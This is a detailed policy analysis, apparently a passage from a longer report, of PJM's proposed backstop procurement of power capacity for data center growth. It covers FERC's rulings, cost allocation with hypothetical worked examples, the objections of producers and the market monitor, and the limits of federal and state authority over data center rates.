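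FERC also opened a section 206 case, which would let it replace PJM's terms if it found them unlawful after the hearing. It encouraged PJM to avoid these proceedings by making a new section 205 filing that addressed FERC's concerns.

That invitation suited both PJM and FERC. PJM would get a decision within 60 days on terms it had written. FERC could get the changes it wanted without a long case, even though the *NRG* ruling bars it from rewriting a section 205 filing.

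PJM accepted the invitation within a month. It presented the changes to a special meeting of the Members Committee on 22 October, a week before filing them, rather than using the Fast Path again. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026) reported that PJM had fixed all three problems largely as FERC had suggested.

### Dividing the cost

PJM divides its region into zones, which roughly match the territories of its large utilities. In the July plan, each zone's share of the backstop charges depended on how much PJM expected the zone's summer load to grow between 2026 and 2028. PJM would have used forecasts for both years and kept the shares fixed for 15 years.

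This made a lot of money depend on forecasts that PJM was already trying to improve. If a developer told a utility about a data center but never built it, the project could still raise the zone's share until 2043. The utility would have no data center to bill, so its other customers might have to pay. The utilities' coalition had warned in June about this kind of cost shift.

In October PJM changed how it would divide the bill. Charges would now depend on the growth in large loads between the actual 2026 summer peak and the forecast for the 2028/2029 delivery year, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Electric distributors, the regulated companies that own local power lines, would have to report their firm large-load growth to PJM before it started taking offers in March.

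In a hypothetical example with two zones, all growth comes from data centers, and PJM buys 1,000 MW of capacity at $555 per megawatt-day. If the ordinary auction price is $325, the backstop has to cover the remaining $230 per megawatt-day, or about $84 million a year.

| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| **July plan** | | |
| Data center load forecast for summer 2026 | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Data center load forecast for summer 2028 | 3,000 MW | 2,500 MW |
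| Growth | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Share of the charge | 50% | 50% |
| Annual charge | $42 million | $42 million |
| **October plan** | | |
| Data center load at the actual 2026 peak | 1,200 MW | 500 MW |
| Firm data center load for 2028/2029 | 3,000 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Growth | 1,800 MW | 600 MW |
| Share of the charge | 75% | 25% |
| Annual charge | $63 million | $21 million |

Zone B saves half its money because 1,400 MW of its expected data centers have made no firm commitment. Zone A's bill rises by half, even though its own growth figure has fallen slightly. The zones are dividing a fixed amount, so whatever one of them saves, the other has to pay. (In practice PJM would probably also buy less if so many projects dropped out of the forecast, and both bills would be smaller.)

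The new method is fairer to zones with many speculative projects, but it gives utilities a reason to underreport expected demand. A utility that leaves out a likely data center lowers its zone's share of the bill, while the whole region bears the risk of a shortage if the data center opens. This problem was worse in the coalition's plan, which would have let utilities choose how much to buy. Under the October plan, utilities would only report facts about their customers, but they would still have some say over which projects to call firm.

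PJM's board said in its July decision that distributors would have to supply the data PJM needed to run the backstop (PJM, 2026). On 9 October FERC gave PJM a new way to check that data by accepting its definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of such customers (Troutman Energy Report). A common definition makes it harder for two utilities to classify similar data centers differently. FERC rejected the rest of the filing, partly because some of it appeared to be outside federal jurisdiction.

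PJM would still bill load-serving entities, and states would decide how to divide the cost between data centers and households.

### Leaving PJM

A 15-year charge needs some protection because utilities can take their transmission lines out of PJM. If one did, PJM might struggle to collect the charge from customers in that area, and the remaining companies would have to make up the difference.

Troutman Energy Report describes the provision that FERC sent to hearing as one about transmission owners, while PJM Inside Lines refers to load-serving entities. The two accounts probably differ because PJM changed who would be responsible. Under the July plan, a transmission owner leaving PJM had to pay or secure everything its area still owed. Under the October plan, a load-serving entity that leaves PJM remains responsible for its own backstop charges for the rest of the term.

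The difference matters most in states where customers can choose their electricity supplier. There, the transmission owner delivers the power, but other companies may buy much of it. Under the July rule, the owner could have had to guarantee those companies' debts.

If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW and the auction price stayed at $325, an area responsible for a tenth of the bill would owe about $57 million a year. If its utility left PJM after five years of a 15-year term, $573 million would still be outstanding. A transmission owner that had to pay or secure such a sum might decide to stay in PJM for that reason alone. That would protect other customers but weaken the owner's ability to bargain by threatening to leave.

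The October version puts the debt on the companies that would have paid the charges anyway. But PJM would have to collect from a company that no longer trades in its markets, and a bankrupt supplier might pay very little, so PJM still needs collateral.

### Collateral

PJM buys and sells on behalf of its members, so it asks them for security in case they fail to pay. In most of its markets, debts last weeks or months, but a load-serving entity in the backstop could owe money until 2043. Under the July plan, if one defaulted, the others would have to cover what it owed.

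High collateral protects those other companies, but it is expensive. A supplier must set aside cash or pay a bank for a guarantee, and it will try to recover the expense from customers. Both are harder for a small supplier than for a large utility with a strong credit rating and customers who cannot leave.

A company with a tenth of the bill would owe about $860 million over 15 years. If PJM based collateral on everything the company still owed, each percentage point of collateral required would tie up $8.6 million at the start. At 10%, the company would have to post $86 million, equal to a year and a half of charges.

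In October PJM proposed a lower uniform credit rate and revised payment terms. PJM Inside Lines presents the change as a compromise between guarding against defaults and giving companies more flexibility. The lower rate would shift some risk to other members, who would have less security to draw on if a company defaulted, although a smaller purchase would also make any default smaller. FERC will have to judge whether the reduction goes too far.

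The consulting firm ICF concluded that PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces risks for utilities (Howland, 2026).

### Other changes

In October, PJM removed the opt-out for municipal utilities and cooperatives that could not charge the cost to the large customers responsible for it.

The case for removing the opt-out is reasonable. Many municipal and cooperative utilities set their own rates, so they can often choose to charge a data center more. If they opted out while PJM bought the same amount of capacity, customers elsewhere would pay for growth in the municipal utility's area. But a small cooperative's contract with a data center may not let it add a new charge. A few thousand households could then have to pay the cooperative's share of the backstop, and the October plan no longer lets it opt out.

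The other opt-out remains available to areas that reduce their peak consumption through programs set out in state law. PJM now wants a plan that lasts at least five years, which is stricter than before but only a third as long as the longest backstop commitments.

PJM also made it easier for developers to take part. They would have to prove they control the site only if PJM was not already studying the project for a grid connection, and they would have more time to correct mistakes after the offer deadline. PJM also clarified when reductions in consumption and small local power sources can count against the amount it needs to buy.

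### The new timetable

| Step | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Offers open | 30 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Offers close | 21 October 2026 | 28 March 2027 |
| PJM sets the final target | 18 November 2026 | 28 April 2027 |
| PJM announces the winners | 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |

The suspension ends around the end of February, so the March start PJM chose is almost the earliest the September order allowed. PJM's staff had proposed the same month in April, but the board abandoned it in May after criticism from FERC. FERC's order has now led PJM to return to March.

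PJM therefore spent part of the time between May and September on a plan it had to revise. It might have avoided some of this by settling the cost allocation before filing. But FERC accepted most of the July plan, so PJM has only a few terms left to defend.

The delay does give data centers and power producers more time to sign private contracts, which was the staff's original reason for choosing March.

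The delay hurts plants that could open early. The procurement is supposed to fill a gap in the delivery year that begins on 1 June 2028. Winners would have had 18 months to prepare for that date under the July plan, and would now have less than 13. That may be enough for some batteries or upgrades to existing plants, but a developer could hardly build a large gas plant from scratch in that time. If PJM keeps June 2043 as the end of all commitments, fewer projects will be able to earn the guaranteed price for the full 15 years.

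The purchase would also come after the next ordinary capacity auction instead of before it. Developers must now make their offers for 2029/2030 without knowing whether they will win a better price in the backstop.

### Why PJM may need much less

PJM no longer treats 6,831 MW as the likely size of the purchase. It plans to recalculate the shortfall with newer information, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the result could be as low as 630 MW, as Howland reported on 3 November. They based this on regional utilities' lower forecasts of large loads.

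The reduction in demand behind that estimate must be very large. For 2027/2028, PJM needed 0.926 MW of rated capacity for each megawatt of peak demand. If the ratio for the following year is similar and lower demand explains the whole change, the expected peak has fallen by about 6,700 MW:

(6,831 − 630) ÷ 0.926 = about 6,700 MW

That is more than the data center growth that PJM blamed for most of the December 2025 shortfall. Private contracts and commitments to cut consumption could explain some of the difference, but Jefferies attributes it to the forecasts.

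The maximum cost would fall in proportion:

| | Buying 6,831 MW | Buying 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payments at $555 per megawatt-day | $1.38 billion | $128 million |
| Payments over 15 years | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Annual backstop charge if the auction price is $325 | $573 million | $53 million |

A 630 MW backstop would pay for roughly 800 MW of new gas turbines, since PJM counts only part of a turbine's output as dependable. One large power station could supply that. The signatories had wanted a far larger program, and the DOE's publicity had mentioned more than $15 billion of new plants.

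A small target would also change which projects could win. If PJM still ranks offers by starting year before price, a few projects that are ready in 2028 could fill the whole target, leaving nothing for a cheaper gas plant due in 2031. Under the October timetable, developers would have to make their offers before they knew the target. A developer might spend money on an offer for a late but inexpensive plant if the target were 6,831 MW, but probably not if it were 630 MW.

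Lower forecasts weaken the case for making customers pay for 15 years, but they don't prove that the shortage was mostly imaginary. PJM would have been wrong to buy thousands of megawatts for data centers that were not coming. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor, who had criticized PJM's forecasts, urged it to go further and delay the December capacity auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

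The target covers only the shortfall for 2028/2029. A data center that misses that year may open in 2030, and the region would still need power plants for it. Utilities' forecasts can also be too low, especially if reporting more growth means paying a larger share of the backstop. The 630 MW figure is Jefferies' low estimate, and PJM would not set the actual target until 28 April. Buying that much would be a sensible response to a small one-year shortage, but it would do little about the 24 GW gap that Advanced Energy United predicted for 2030.

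### What FERC can do next

FERC has until about 28 December to act on the October filing, assuming PJM did not ask for a later effective date and does not amend the filing first. If PJM amended the filing after 31 December, FERC's new 60-day deadline would fall after 1 March, and PJM might have to postpone the purchase again unless FERC acted early.

If FERC accepts the filing without another long suspension, PJM can open the offers on schedule. FERC would then have little reason to continue the paper hearing, since PJM would have replaced the terms in dispute. Opponents could still challenge an order issued on 28 December by requesting a rehearing by 27 January. If FERC did not respond to a request made on the last day, they could go to court from late February until 27 April. Developers and their banks would probably know by 10 May whether someone had sued, but not who would win.

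FERC could also accept the new terms and suspend them, as it did in September. Another five-month suspension would last until late May 2027, after the date PJM wants to announce the winners. A suspension seems unlikely if PJM has followed FERC's suggestions, because FERC invited the new filing to avoid a long hearing.

The procurement could continue after a rejection. FERC has already accepted the July plan, and unless PJM withdraws it, the plan can take effect when the suspension ends, even if the hearing is unfinished. PJM would need new dates, and FERC could later change the three disputed terms through the section 206 case. PJM would probably be reluctant to choose plants under those conditions. It could instead file a third version, which would give FERC another 60 days and likely push the purchase into the spring or later.

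If FERC does nothing by its deadline, the October plan takes effect by law. A tied vote could cause this, but FERC had five members as of August, so a tie would require one to be absent or step aside. PJM could then start the purchase in March without a FERC order explaining why the new terms were lawful, and opponents could still take the case to court.

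## Why do power producers and the market monitor object?

Power producers object that PJM would pay new plants more than existing ones and make customers bear risks that investors normally take. The market monitor is more concerned about bills, arguing that data centers have already added billions of dollars to other customers' costs and should provide their own power plants. Consumer advocates mostly agree with the monitor and also think PJM's price limit is too high.

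### What the producers want

The Electric Power Supply Association (EPSA) is the national trade group for independent power producers. After prices in the 2026/2027 auction reached the cap, its president, Todd Snitchler, said the region would not keep its old plants or get new ones without market stability. EPSA's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal* called for "market signals, not political agendas" to guide decisions.

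Some of the largest plant owners were more accommodating. In their *Joint Stakeholder Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026), Constellation, Vistra and Earthrise supported a one-time purchase in September, sized to the latest auction's shortfall. But they wrote that backstops shift risk "from asset owners to ratepayers" and asked PJM to limit the effect on its ordinary market.

These companies did not object to long commitments themselves. CSIS notes that before the White House event, Constellation, Calpine and Talen had joined Amazon, Google and Microsoft in proposing a backstop with multiyear prices. The February *Joint Stakeholder Proposal* (2026) from Constellation, Vistra, AlphaGen and Earthrise would have let some existing plants take part if they were otherwise likely to close. A plant could show financial trouble if it had received certain state subsidies or had asked to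 shut down before 2026. Companies with aging plants stood to gain from that provision.

Investors expected the White House plan to hurt existing power plant owners. On 16 January, Constellation's shares fell about 11–12%, to roughly $301 (Particle News, *Constellation Energy Sinks 12% on Reported White House Push*, 2026). By late morning Talen was down 6.5%, while GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, was up 7.7% and the grid contractor Quanta Services was up 6.7% (Kilgore, *These stocks have the most to lose from Trump's push*, 2026). Talen's shares had risen 86% in 2025 and Constellation's 58%, so the day's losses reversed only part of those gains. The falls are evidence about expected profits, but offer little evidence about whether the grid would become less reliable. Nor is it possible to tell from them whether investors were more worried about the extended price cap or about new competitors.

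### Paying new plants more than existing ones

The table shows a large price gap between two plants, each with 1,000 MW of rated capacity. The new plant has an agreed price of $555 per megawatt-day, which is PJM's limit on the average price.

| Auction price | Existing plant's annual capacity revenue | New plant's annual capacity revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $37 million | $203 million |
| $325 (the current cap) | $119 million | $203 million |
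| $600 (possible only without the collar) | $219 million | $203 million |

At the cap, the new plant earns $84 million a year more for the same capacity. Vistra, commenting through its subsidiary Dynegy in PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), wanted a single price and warned that paying different prices "would likely undermine price signals" and cause plants to close early.

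This makes good economic sense. If a 50-year-old plant closes because its owner can't justify a repair, PJM loses capacity that might have been cheaper to keep than to replace. Constellation, Vistra and Earthrise count more than 36 GW of plants over 50 years old in the region, and say each is one major mechanical failure away from retirement.

Prices do seem to affect whether owners retire their plants. Constellation told FERC, in a case reported by Utility Dive, that owners of more than 1 GW of plants reversed their plans to retire them after the price for 2025/2026 rose to about $270. But the cap is now higher, at $325, which is eleven times the 2024/2025 price. The reversals suggest that many old plants can stay open at the capped price, and they aren't evidence that those plants need $555.

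Paying everyone the higher price would also be expensive. PJM bought about 138 GW in July, so an extra $230 per megawatt-day would have cost $11.6 billion a year, compared with $573 million if it were paid only on the backstop's original target. Most of the $11.6 billion would go to plants that would have stayed open anyway. That is a strong reason to treat new plants differently, at least for a short time.

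Producers also worry that new plants would push down the auction price. Backstop winners would have to offer their capacity at $0, and if the expected data centers never opened, the region could have a surplus. CSIS warned that this could force the closure of the plants the White House wanted to preserve.

Constellation, Vistra and Earthrise proposed to keep the backstop plants, and an equal amount of data center demand, out of the ordinary auction until 2043. PJM would exclude all the plants even if only some of the demand appeared. In one of the companies' examples, PJM buys 10,000 MW for data centers but only 5,000 MW of demand arrives. The surplus 5,000 MW would compete with existing plants under PJM's rules, but the companies' proposal would keep it out of the auction, so existing plants could go on selling that amount, worth about $593 million a year at the price cap.

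This would protect old plants from a forecasting mistake, but customers, having paid for too many plants, would lose the lower auction prices that a surplus normally brings. PJM did not include the rule in its July filing. The risk of a glut is also much smaller if PJM buys only 630 MW, the low estimate that Howland reported in November.

### Who takes the risk of a new plant

The producers are right that a 15-year guarantee moves risk to customers, who would cover the difference if capacity prices collapsed. If PJM bought its full original target at $555 and the auction price fell back to its 2024/2025 level of $28.92, the annual backstop charge would rise from $573 million to $1.3 billion. But the owner would still face construction overruns, delay penalties and uncertain income from selling electricity.

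PJM replies that few investors will build power plants on the basis of one-year prices. In May, its chief executive, David Mills, called the current situation untenable, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM To Lead Market Reform Effort To Support Generation Investment and Reliability*. One of the three reforms PJM suggested would cover most demand with long-term commitments, so it seems to see the financing problem as more than temporary.

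MN8 Energy, a solar and storage company, agreed that new plants need long-term buyers. It told PJM that the capped price was too low for new plants and that buyers would be reluctant to pay much more even after 2030, since they would expect PJM to keep prices down. MN8's comments support both sides of the dispute, because they suggest that developers need long contracts partly because PJM has made the ordinary price harder to trust.

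The recent record is mixed. Aurora Energy Research's *PJM Reliability Backstop Auction Considerations* (2026) gives the rated capacity of new plants in each delivery year:

| Delivery year | Auction price per megawatt-day | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 0.5 GW |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 0.9 GW |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | 2.7 GW |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | 0.8 GW |

A much higher price did not bring a steady increase in supply, but PJM held these auctions too close to the delivery years for a developer to respond to a high price by building a large gas plant in time. Developers built many gas plants in PJM during the 2010s without a 15-year guarantee from PJM, so one-year prices can support investment in some conditions. Gas was cheap then, and few people expected the government to cap the capacity price.

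The producers also point to the projects that have applied in Cycle 1, PJM's latest round of grid connection studies, which total about 220 GW. That is more than the region's peak demand, but many applicants will drop out, and some may have applied in the hope of a long contract. The case for long contracts therefore looks stronger than the case against them, though that does not mean ordinary customers should guarantee them.

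### Whether intervention leads to more intervention

Constellation, Vistra and Earthrise argue that one backstop will create the need for another. A developer who could earn $325 for one year in the ordinary auction, or perhaps $555 for 15 years in a backstop, has a reason to wait for the backstop. If enough developers wait, the ordinary auction falls short again and PJM has to run another backstop.

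PJM describes the backstop as a one-time action, but it introduced the price collar for two years and then extended it for two more. Investors therefore have reason to doubt that the backstop will be the last temporary measure. A FERC commissioner wrote that PJM had been in "a constant state of triage" for years, as it ran auctions close together and rewrote its rules (FERC, 2026).

The price cap may also lead to further shortages. Policy Gradients' *Speaking with a Manager*, an essay from a Washington think tank, argues that the cap makes bills easier to pay now but "tomorrow's shortage harder to solve".

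Still, intervention probably did not cause most of the current shortage. FERC approved the first collar only in April 2025, eight months before PJM missed its target, and data center demand had grown faster than anyone could build large plants. The argument is more convincing as a warning about shortages in the 2030s.

### Letting data centers find their own supply

Many producers would prefer data centers to sign contracts directly with power plants. MN8 explained that such contracts can be cheaper because a data center with a flexible opening date might accept a late plant in return for a lower price, and a buyer with several suppliers could tolerate one failure. PJM has to write one set of terms for everyone. Developers will charge more to cover their risk or stay away if those terms are strict, and plants may not open on time if they are loose.

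Some of these deals are happening. In October, Google and Constellation agreed on a deal that added 890 MW of nuclear supply, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). That is 13% of the backstop's original target, before adjusting for the plants' ratings.

But a data center that can connect to the grid without a contract may leave the expense to others. MN8 expected the threat of losing power first in a shortage to persuade data centers to sign. FERC rejected PJM's version of that threat on 9 October, which weakens MN8's argument. Private contracts can also favor owners of existing plants without fixing the shortage. If a data center buys the output of an old nuclear plant, the owner may get a better price, but the region has no more power than before.

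### The market monitor's case

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimated in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) that data centers had added $23 billion to existing customers' capacity costs. That would be nearly half of the $47.2 billion total for the three most recent auctions at the time.

The figure is so large because everyone pays the same price for capacity. Suppose customers need 135,000 MW at $200 per megawatt-day, and another 5,000 MW of demand from data centers raises the price to $325. Capacity for the data centers costs $593 million a year, but the other customers pay an extra $6.2 billion.

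Any such estimate depends on a hypothetical auction without data centers, in which owners might have closed more plants. Most of the $23 billion is a transfer from customers to plant owners, not the cost of building anything. Producers believe those high prices attract new supply, but customers have so far received little of it despite paying a great deal.

The monitor would make data centers responsible for their own supply:

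1. PJM would leave data centers that were not running by 1 June 2026 out of the ordinary auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030.
2. Load-serving entities would require each new data center to sign a 15-year contract with a new plant. The contract would cover the data center's demand and a share of the region's reserves.
3. Data centers without a contract would bid for new plants in a separate auction, and PJM would match the winners.
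4. A data center that did neither would have to cut its consumption when supply was short.

PJM would not guarantee these contracts, so if a data center failed, the plant's owner would have no claim on other customers. The monitor argues that PJM's plan, by contrast, leaves other customers with the final risk if either the data center or the plant is never built.

This is the clearest way to protect existing customers, but it would slow down data centers. PJM expected about 32 GW of new data center demand by 2030 and only 6–12 GW of likely new supply, according to Particle News' *PJM and Data Center Groups Ask FERC*. On those numbers, at least 20 GW of that demand would have to wait, accept power cuts or pay for many more plants. Smaller data center companies could struggle most, since CSIS doubts they have the credit to take on a 15-year liability.

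Existing plant owners would lose too, because removing data centers from the ordinary auction would lower its price. The monitor also wanted to end the price floor. On a related question, the monitor proposed in 2025 that data centers wait in a queue until there was enough capacity for them (Monitoring Analytics (2025)). The PJM Power Providers Group, a trade group for plant owners in the region, and the data center industry both asked FERC to dismiss the monitor's complaint.

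### Objections to the price and to the list of eligible plants

The Illinois attorney general and consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, New Jersey, Illinois and Washington, D.C., asked FERC to reject the July plan. They argued that PJM had not proved a shortage existed and had included no protection against sellers using market power to raise prices. Data center costs could add as much as $562 million to the bills of existing customers of two Maryland utilities, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (*OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM 'backstop' procurement of generation*).

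The advocates said PJM had based its $555 limit on the cost of a one-year commitment, although a 15-year guarantee makes a plant cheaper to finance. Their objection has merit, since the limit is 92% above PJM's $289 estimate of what a new plant needs from the capacity market in its first year. But the right limit is probably somewhat above $289. The monitor also wanted a limit based on a new turbine's costs, and expected it to exceed the one-year figure because the owner would recover its investment over 15 years instead of 20.

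PJM also planned to reduce its target to account for private contracts, even those as short as five years. The advocates asked why five years was enough in a private deal if PJM itself needed to offer 15. A private buyer might pay more per year or take other risks, but PJM would be counting a plant as a solution to the shortage even though the plant's contract could end in the early 2030s.

They wanted the buyers to decide how much to purchase. PJM had strongly preferred this in mid-February, but by 5 March it planned to set the amount itself, according to Joint Consumer Advocates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments* (2026).

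The objectors disagreed most openly about which plants should qualify:

| Who | What should qualify |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania governor's office | New plants and the added output from upgrades; delayed retirements only with safeguards |
| Maryland's consumer advocate | Supply that has never sold capacity in a PJM auction, and closed plants that need substantial investment to reopen |
| Market monitor | New plants only, with no upgrades or reductions in consumption |
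| Constellation, Vistra, AlphaGen and Earthrise | New supply and some existing plants likely to close |
| Voltus, which pays customers to cut consumption | Any new supply, including upgrades, imports and reduced consumption |

Shapiro's office warned PJM against "shell games" in which owners relabel old plants as new. State legislators made a similar request in a letter published by the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators, and also wanted PJM to keep the price cap. PJM's July plan excluded plants at risk of closing but allowed upgrades and reductions in consumption. The monitor's narrower list would prevent more abuse but also exclude some of the fastest ways to add capacity.

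Clean energy groups were more worried about grid connections. The Sierra Club told PJM that the shortage was mainly a failure to connect waiting projects, and that preventing "premature" retirements should not be a goal. Vistra held the opposite view on retirements. The head of Advanced Energy United said its industry would be "first in line" if the auction was fair, but that PJM had to make it easier to connect before then (Advanced Energy United's *New Data Center Proposal for PJM Raises More Questions Than It Answers*).

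Battery developers may do well, because PJM would choose the earliest projects first and batteries are quick to build. The Natural Resources Defense Council largely supported the purchase but planned to file a protest, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. The council wanted states and utilities to charge the costs directly to data centers.

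### What FERC has decided, and what could go to court

| Argument | FERC's response |
|---|---|
| The price cap discourages investment | FERC extended the cap in April 2026 as a temporary measure |
| PJM should not pay new plants more or commit customers for 15 years | FERC accepted both terms in September |
| The $555 limit is too high | FERC accepted the limit |
| The shortage is unproven | FERC accepted the purchase, but PJM will recalculate the amount |
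| Customers may have to pay for data centers | Left open; FERC questioned how PJM would divide the cost |
| PJM can make data centers wait for new supply | FERC denied the monitor's complaint in March |
| Data centers without their own supply should lose power first | FERC rejected PJM's proposal in October |

The March 23 decision (Public Citizen, 2026) did not settle the monitor's broader case. FERC said it was considering the same issues in other proceedings, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. In the October decision, FERC found that PJM's plan to cut off data centers that bring no supply intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). This was a more serious setback for the monitor, whose own plan also relies on such cutoffs.

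Producers' best argument on appeal is probably discrimination, because FERC has taken it seriously before. In 2009 FERC refused to lengthen a price guarantee for new plants in PJM, reasoning that new and existing plants both provide reliability and should get the same price. New England's grid operator later let new plants keep their first auction price for seven years. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit told FERC to explain why it had allowed this after refusing a longer guarantee in PJM, and in 2020 FERC ended New England's guarantee for future plants.

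PJM can answer that the backstop is a single purchase to fill a measured shortage, and that existing plants that have already sold their capacity cannot fill it. That is a real difference, and courts usually defer to FERC on economic questions. But FERC would have to explain the difference, and producers beat FERC in court in the *NRG* case.

The consumer advocates could argue that FERC accepted the $555 limit without enough protection against market power. They will have a harder time arguing that PJM overstated the shortage if PJM buys much less.

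Timing may be an obstacle to a court challenge. Requests for rehearing of the September order were due by 29 October, and a party that filed on the last day would have until about the end of January 2027 to go to court. A court might find a challenge premature while FERC is still considering three of the plan's terms. A company that missed the October deadline can contest FERC's next order, but FERC could reply that objections to the price limit or the 15-year term come too late.

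## Can FERC make data centers pay, or is that for the states?

FERC can approve charges on the load-serving entities that supply data centers, but only states can decide how much of those charges a data center pays. By late 2026 regulators in at least Ohio, Virginia and Indiana had approved special rates for very large users. FERC has also blocked PJM's plan to cut off data centers that bring no new supply, largely because it thought the plan intruded on the states' authority.

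### Where federal authority ends

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the electricity. It does not give FERC authority over "any other sale", mainly retail sales to homes and businesses. It also leaves power plants and local distribution lines mostly to the states.

A data center normally buys its electricity at retail. It may use as much power as a city, but legally it is an end customer, like a household.

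Wholesale and retail prices affect each other, so disputes over the boundary often go to court. The Supreme Court ruled on it twice in 2016. The first case, *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, began after FERC told grid operators to pay customers who cut their consumption when wholesale prices were high, at the same rate as power plants. The power producers' trade group sued, arguing that FERC was in effect regulating retail customers.

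The Court sided with FERC, 6–2. The payments took place in the wholesale market and directly affected wholesale prices, so FERC could regulate them "no matter the effect on retail rates". FERC's case was also stronger because customers took part voluntarily and states could forbid them from doing so.

In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Maryland order because it replaced a wholesale rate that FERC had approved. Maryland wanted a new gas plant and doubted that PJM's capacity auction would bring one. It ordered its utilities to sign a 20-year contract for differences that would give a developer a fixed price whatever PJM's auction paid.

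PJM's backstop uses nearly the same kind of contract. PJM can offer it because the payments would be part of a tariff that FERC supervises, whereas *Hughes* bars a state from topping up the auction price. The ruling therefore limits what Governor Shapiro could do if Pennsylvania did "go at it alone". The Court did not rule out other ways for states to get plants built, such as tax incentives, direct subsidies or state-owned plants, as long as the state does not tie its payments to the auction.

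### Following one dollar

Suppose the auction price is below the price PJM has agreed with a new plant, and PJM owes the owner one dollar. The dollar reaches a customer in four steps:

1. PJM assigns the dollar to a zone, using the growth formula it revised in October.
2. PJM bills the load-serving entities in that zone. Under the July plan, it would bill only the suppliers of the large loads responsible if the local utility identified those customers.
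3. The load-serving entity recovers the dollar from its customers. In Virginia the utility usually fills this role itself, and the state commission sets its rates. In Ohio, Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey, customers can choose a supplier, whose contract with them determines what it can pass on.
4. The customer pays. Households that have never chosen a supplier get a default price from their utility, and the companies that supply this power include the charges they expect in their offers.

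States can decide how to divide a FERC-approved wholesale cost among customers, but they generally can't stop a utility from recovering it. In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), the Supreme Court held that state regulators must accept wholesale costs that FERC has approved when they set retail rates. A state commission that dislikes the backstop therefore can't protect households by making the utility absorb its cost.

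The hypothetical Zone A, which owed $63 million a year under the October formula, shows how much depends on the state. Its assumed peak demand is 12,000 MW, including 3,000 MW from data centers. Without a separate rate for data centers, the state might divide the charge among customer groups according to their shares of peak demand.

| Customers | Peak demand | Share of each dollar | Annual cost without a separate rate | Annual cost if data centers pay it all |
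|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 3,000 MW | 25 cents | $15.75 million | $63 million |
| Households | 5,000 MW | 42 cents | $26.25 million | $0 |
| Other businesses | 4,000 MW | 33 cents | $21 million | $0 |

With two million households in the zone, each would pay about $13 a year. The amount is small, but households together would pay more than data centers for plants that PJM bought because of data centers. If the state instead split the charge according to total consumption, data centers would pay a larger share because they run day and night.

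The state also needs contracts that take effect before a data center opens, with minimum payments and a cancellation fee, to protect other customers if it never opens. A state rate for backstop charges would not undo the price increase that data centers have caused in the ordinary capacity auction, and every customer's supplier pays that higher price.

### State rates for large users

Some states had already acted by May, when PJM reminded the governors of their promise to charge data centers. The rates below require large users to pay for a minimum share of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

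| State and utility | Who must pay | Length of commitment | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | New data centers above 25 MW | Up to 12 years, including the first years of growth | 85% of reserved demand |
| Virginia (Dominion) | Users of 25 MW or more | 14 years | 85% for power lines, 60% for generation |
| Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power) | Large sites, starting at 70 MW | 12 years after a growth period of up to five | 80% of reserved demand |

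A data center that reserves 200 MW from Dominion but uses only 80 MW would pay for 170 MW of power lines and 120 MW of generation. Virginia's commission approved these terms in November 2025, and they take effect in January 2027.

Ohio's rate is less useful for the backstop. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own the power plants, so the 85% minimum pays for its wires. The backstop charge would go to the data center's supplier, which may be another company. Ohio would still need a way to make sure the charge went only to suppliers of growing data centers.

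The rate has been good at exposing weak projects, though. Data centers had requested about 30 GW from AEP Ohio before regulators approved the rate in July 2025, and about 13 GW remained afterward. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real and moved to a cheaper state, but demand from a developer that won't pay for most of the power it has reserved is a poor reason to buy a power plant.

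The contracts may also end before PJM's backstop payments do. A data center that signed a 12-year commitment in Ohio in 2027 could leave in 2039, but the payments were due to run until 2043. Indiana's longer commitment would come closer to lasting that long. However, Indiana Michigan Power has usually arranged its own capacity outside PJM's auction, and PJM exempted such utilities from the backstop charge.

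Other states have taken partial steps. Maryland's Next Generation Energy Act of 2025 requires utilities to propose separate rates for users of at least 100 MW. Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model rate in November 2025 but left utilities free to adopt something else.

These differences between states' terms are a problem for PJM because one auction serves the whole region. A developer can build where the terms are least strict, and the households there are then the most likely to pay.

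### Promises to pay

The largest technology companies have said they are willing to pay their share. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. In March Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the generation they need and to pay for the related grid upgrades, whether or not they use the power.

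The pledge goes further than anything PJM can require of a retail customer, but it is voluntary. A utility cannot collect on it unless the company also signs a contract or the state writes the terms into a rate. The pledge also leaves out the smaller developers who build data centers and look for tenants later, and they are the most likely to cancel a project.

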